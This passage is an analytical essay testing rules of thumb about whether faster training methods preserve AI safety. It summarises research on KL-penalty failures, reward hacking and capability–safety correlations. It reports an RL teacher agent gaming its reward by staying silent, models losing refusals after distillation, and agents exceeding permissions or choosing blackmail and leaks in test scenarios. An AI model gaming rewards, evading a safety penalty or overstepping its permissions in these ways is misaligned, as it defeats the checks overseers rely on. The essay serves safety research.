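This rule predicts that a learner will be less safe if its source contains no failures or hazards, even if everything in the source is safe. It applies to the same five cases and to controller tuning with priors learned from earlier data.

The rule is right about the web-trained robots, lost refusals and hidden traits, because the training data in all three left out the hazards that later caused trouble. It is wrong about controller tuning, where the earlier measurements were all safe but the wafer robot had no violations. It is also wrong about the human driving data, since half an hour of ordinary driving contains few near-accidents but still reduced at-fault collisions. Self-play supplied the missing accidents, and the reward penalised them. The result for the skill prior is again mixed.

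In the best count so far, the rule correctly predicted whether safety would improve or worsen in three cases, was wrong in two, and was partly right in one. Some experiments also support the rule's explanation. Unsafe examples made the robot skill prior much safer, and with recorded refusals, robots finished almost no hazardous tasks.

But the rule may have predicted the hidden-trait result correctly by luck. The control students' data also contained no destructive actions, yet those students were far less destructive than the deletion teacher's students, so the missing hazards can't explain the difference. Adding hazards doesn't always make models safer either. When three small models learned from a careful teacher's answers to harmful prompts, two became clearly less safe.

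### A method that leaves the objective unchanged is safe

Under the rule, a method will not reduce safety if it leaves the task's own reward, and therefore the best policy, unchanged. The robot skill prior, the length-scale and potential-based shaping all meet this condition. The rule fails for shaping, because early deaths rose. For the skill prior and the length-scale, it holds in some cases but not others. The length-scale does harm only when the assumption behind it is false.

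Part of the rule's appeal comes from the word "safe". *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that in research on reward shaping, a guarantee of "safety" means the extra reward won't harm learning, not that it will prevent harm to people or property. The paper also warns that faster learning can hide a bad reward, because a designer who sees quick progress may not notice that the extra reward has changed which policies score best.

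Bahrpeyma recommends reporting different kinds of safety separately, including whether shaping preserves the intended best policy and whether the information behind the extra reward stays accurate as the agent reaches new situations. Potential-based shaping guarantees the first, but not the second or stable learning. Bahrpeyma suggests comparing the shaped reward with an outside measure throughout training, and checking for loops that earn reward and for errors at the point where a run ends. These checks could have caught the circling bicycle and the reward for stepping into lava.

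Changing the objective isn't always dangerous, so the reverse rule fails too. Hao's penalty for going near a pillar changed the robot arm's best path and made the arm safer.

### A safe reference protects better if it stays in force

Training can penalise the learner throughout for moving away from a safe reference policy, or it can start the learner as a copy of that policy and then apply no penalty. The rule predicts fewer violations with the penalty.

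None of the eight cases tests this directly. The robot that copied demonstrations and then quickly forgot them fits the rule, as do the chat models that lost their refusals. But these two cases show only that an agent that starts out safe can become less safe, and a permanent penalty might have failed too.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains how a permanent KL penalty can fail even when it is based on trustworthy people. The reference is usually a model trained to imitate those people, and imitation can't establish with certainty what they would never do. Suppose a bank clerk never sends money to an unverified account, but a model of the clerk assigns a 0.1% probability to doing so. An agent that sends the money 0.1% of the time can have zero divergence from the model, although its divergence from the real clerk is infinite.

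The problem is worse in new situations. An ideal imitator would consider every possible explanation of the clerk's behaviour and halve an explanation's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. One explanation is that the clerk will carry on as usual. Another is that the clerk will do so until the first power cut, then do whatever earns the most reward. If there has never been a power cut, the records fit both equally well. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, it gets about a millionth of the first one's weight.

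An agent that follows the second explanation after a power cut therefore has a total divergence of at most about 20 × ln 2, or 13.9, however long it continues. More data on the clerk helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows extremely slowly.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An RL agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral played the student and was also the reference. They capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation at 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

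With a limit of 20, the agent learned to stay silent. The student then often stayed silent too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences produced most of the divergence, and later ones added almost none. With a limit of 10, the agent was silent less consistently. An AI judge preferred the original model's teaching to the agent's in 88.7% of comparisons at the limit of 20 and 84.7% at the limit of 10.

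A silent teacher is not dangerous, and the theorem is about an ideal imitator that nobody can build. The experiment also did not test the argument's assumption that strategies earning nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple. Still, the experiment shows that a small total divergence can allow a large change in behaviour.

A KL penalty can also fail because of rare, large errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether it fails depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In an invented example, some useless outputs mistakenly receive a reward of 1,000, and a policy moves 1% of its probability to them, which raises its average reward by 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 if the reference policy gives these outputs a total probability of one in a million, but about 9.9 if it gives them e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

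Errors are "heavy-tailed" if their probability falls slowly as they get larger, as in the one-in-a-million case. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the reference. With light-tailed errors, weakening the penalty can make the policy more useful. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but warn that future ones may not be.

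The driving policy has a different weakness, because its divergence penalty takes the two policies in the opposite order. Suppose the human-like anchor never makes a certain dangerous move, and the new policy makes it 10% of the time but otherwise copies the anchor. The divergence is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, and multiplying it by the penalty weight of 0.075 gives a penalty of about 0.008. In the usual order, the penalty would be infinite. So the driving penalty encourages human habits but barely discourages inhuman ones, and the policy has to rely on the collision penalty to discourage those.

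Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person assigns to it. If three models put the probability of a risky transfer at 5%, 1% and 0%, the reference uses 0%, and the KL penalty then rules out the transfer. When the models' probabilities differ too much for the agent to choose an action, it asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute this reference efficiently, even approximately, and asking for help uses some of the human time that automation was meant to save.

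### Safety rises with general capability

Under this rule, a method that makes a system more capable should also tend to make it safer. Three cases contradict it. Reward shaping raised both success and early deaths, distillation by Budathoki and colleagues made chat models more useful but less likely to refuse, and a web-trained robot became more likely to complete hazardous tasks as training continued. The evidence from the skill prior is mixed. The other four cases show no clear change in general capability, so the rule can't be applied to them.

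Researchers have also tested the rule by comparing many models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, giving more weight to tests that separated the models well. They then ranked about two dozen chat models by capability and calculated how closely that ranking matched the models' ranking on each safety test. In the table, 100% means the two rankings are identical and −100% means they are reversed.

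| Safety test | What counts as safe | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around refusals | −31.4% |
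| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests correlated highly with capability. Many of these mainly measure whether a model knows the right answer. The results are much less favourable on tests of how a model behaves. The negative result on weapons knowledge is almost guaranteed, because a model that knows more biology will usually score worse on that test.

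The result can depend on the scoring formula. Ren and colleagues used two measures of calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the paper, objected that newer models may be safer because developers gave them more safety training, not because they are more capable. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not evidence of cause, but called them a practical starting point for judging which problems will persist as models grow.

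Later studies mostly give the rule little support. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures accuracy, or whether a model knows the truth, separately from honesty, or whether it tells the truth under pressure. Across 27 models, training computation correlated positively with accuracy (87.3%) but negatively with honesty (−59.9%). *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its tendency to choose safe options.

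Inability can also look like safety, as with a robot that can't recognise a fork. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models that operate phones and measured how often each chose safely when it produced a relevant action. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 had success rates of 53.0% and 52.8% on ordinary phone tasks, but their rates of safe choices were 88.0% and 31.4%. Across all eight models, skill at ordinary tasks had a correlation of 0.91 with producing a relevant action but only 0.24 with choosing safely.

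Newer models follow a similar pattern. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models apply human rights to people's lives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on both, by 0.61 points on capability and 0.11 on avoiding harm.

These studies all compare finished models, which differ in many ways. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) gives more direct evidence by training one model in two ways. The original model completed a task without exceeding its permissions in 72.9% of attempts. Training that rewarded only the task lowered this rate to 25.0%. Training that also penalized violations raised it to 91.7%, and the resulting model also did more useful work than the original. More practice at a task can therefore make a model more or less safe, depending on what the reward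 includes.

### Why the table cannot show how often speed helps

Correlations from a few models can easily mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran several safety tests for AI agents on the same models. Two of the tests seemed to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

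They also found that more knowledgeable models were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. After they added 19 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, though the change could be due to chance. If they had published after the first seven or 21 models, both patterns would have looked more reliable than they were.

The eight cases have a similar problem, because researchers are more likely to study and publish surprising results. Suppose that 70 of 100 fast methods make systems safer, as people expect, and 30 make them less safe. If researchers publish 10% of the expected results and half of the surprising ones, readers will see 7 methods that helped and 15 that did harm. Readers would then think that fast methods usually reduce safety, even though most of the 100 improve it.

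Researchers who introduce a safer method also have a reason to choose tasks on which existing methods do badly, and the results for the robot skill prior come from a paper of this kind. The eight cases are also a selection from that literature that over-represents methods whose side effects researchers had measured. Finding harm in three of the eight would therefore be almost no evidence of how often a new method will cause harm.

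With so few cases, a rule can also look good by luck. If six independent rules each did no better than a coin toss on three cases, there would be a 55% chance that at least one got all three right.

### A combined rule

The eight cases suggest a rule, though none of the sources states or tests it. A faster method is likely to keep a system safe if the information that speeds up learning also separates safe actions from unsafe ones in the situations the learner will meet. Otherwise, safety depends on whether something else separates them, such as a collision penalty or a check for unfamiliar situations.

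This rule fits several cases better than the simpler rules do. The skill prior had no reliable way to recognise unsafe actions, while the safer robot methods checked for unfamiliar situations. The shortest-path reward took the lava into account when measuring distance but still rewarded the agent for stepping into it. In self-play, the collision penalty covered dangers that did not appear in half an hour of human driving. Kaufmann and colleagues' rule about conflicting rewards, which *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* also describes, covers only written reasoning.

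The combined rule also makes some wrong predictions. One small chat model became less safe after training on a careful teacher's answers to harmful prompts, even though most of those answers were plain refusals. Hidden traits are a harder problem because a developer can't tell by reading the data whether it favours unsafe actions, and so can't apply the rule.

A rule that someone writes after seeing the results will fit most of them. A fairer test is to predict the result of an experiment nobody has done, such as the comparison of robots with and without web training. The combined rule predicts that the web-trained robot would bump into fewer unfamiliar objects but would be no better at refusing to put a fork in a socket, unless its demonstrations included refusals.
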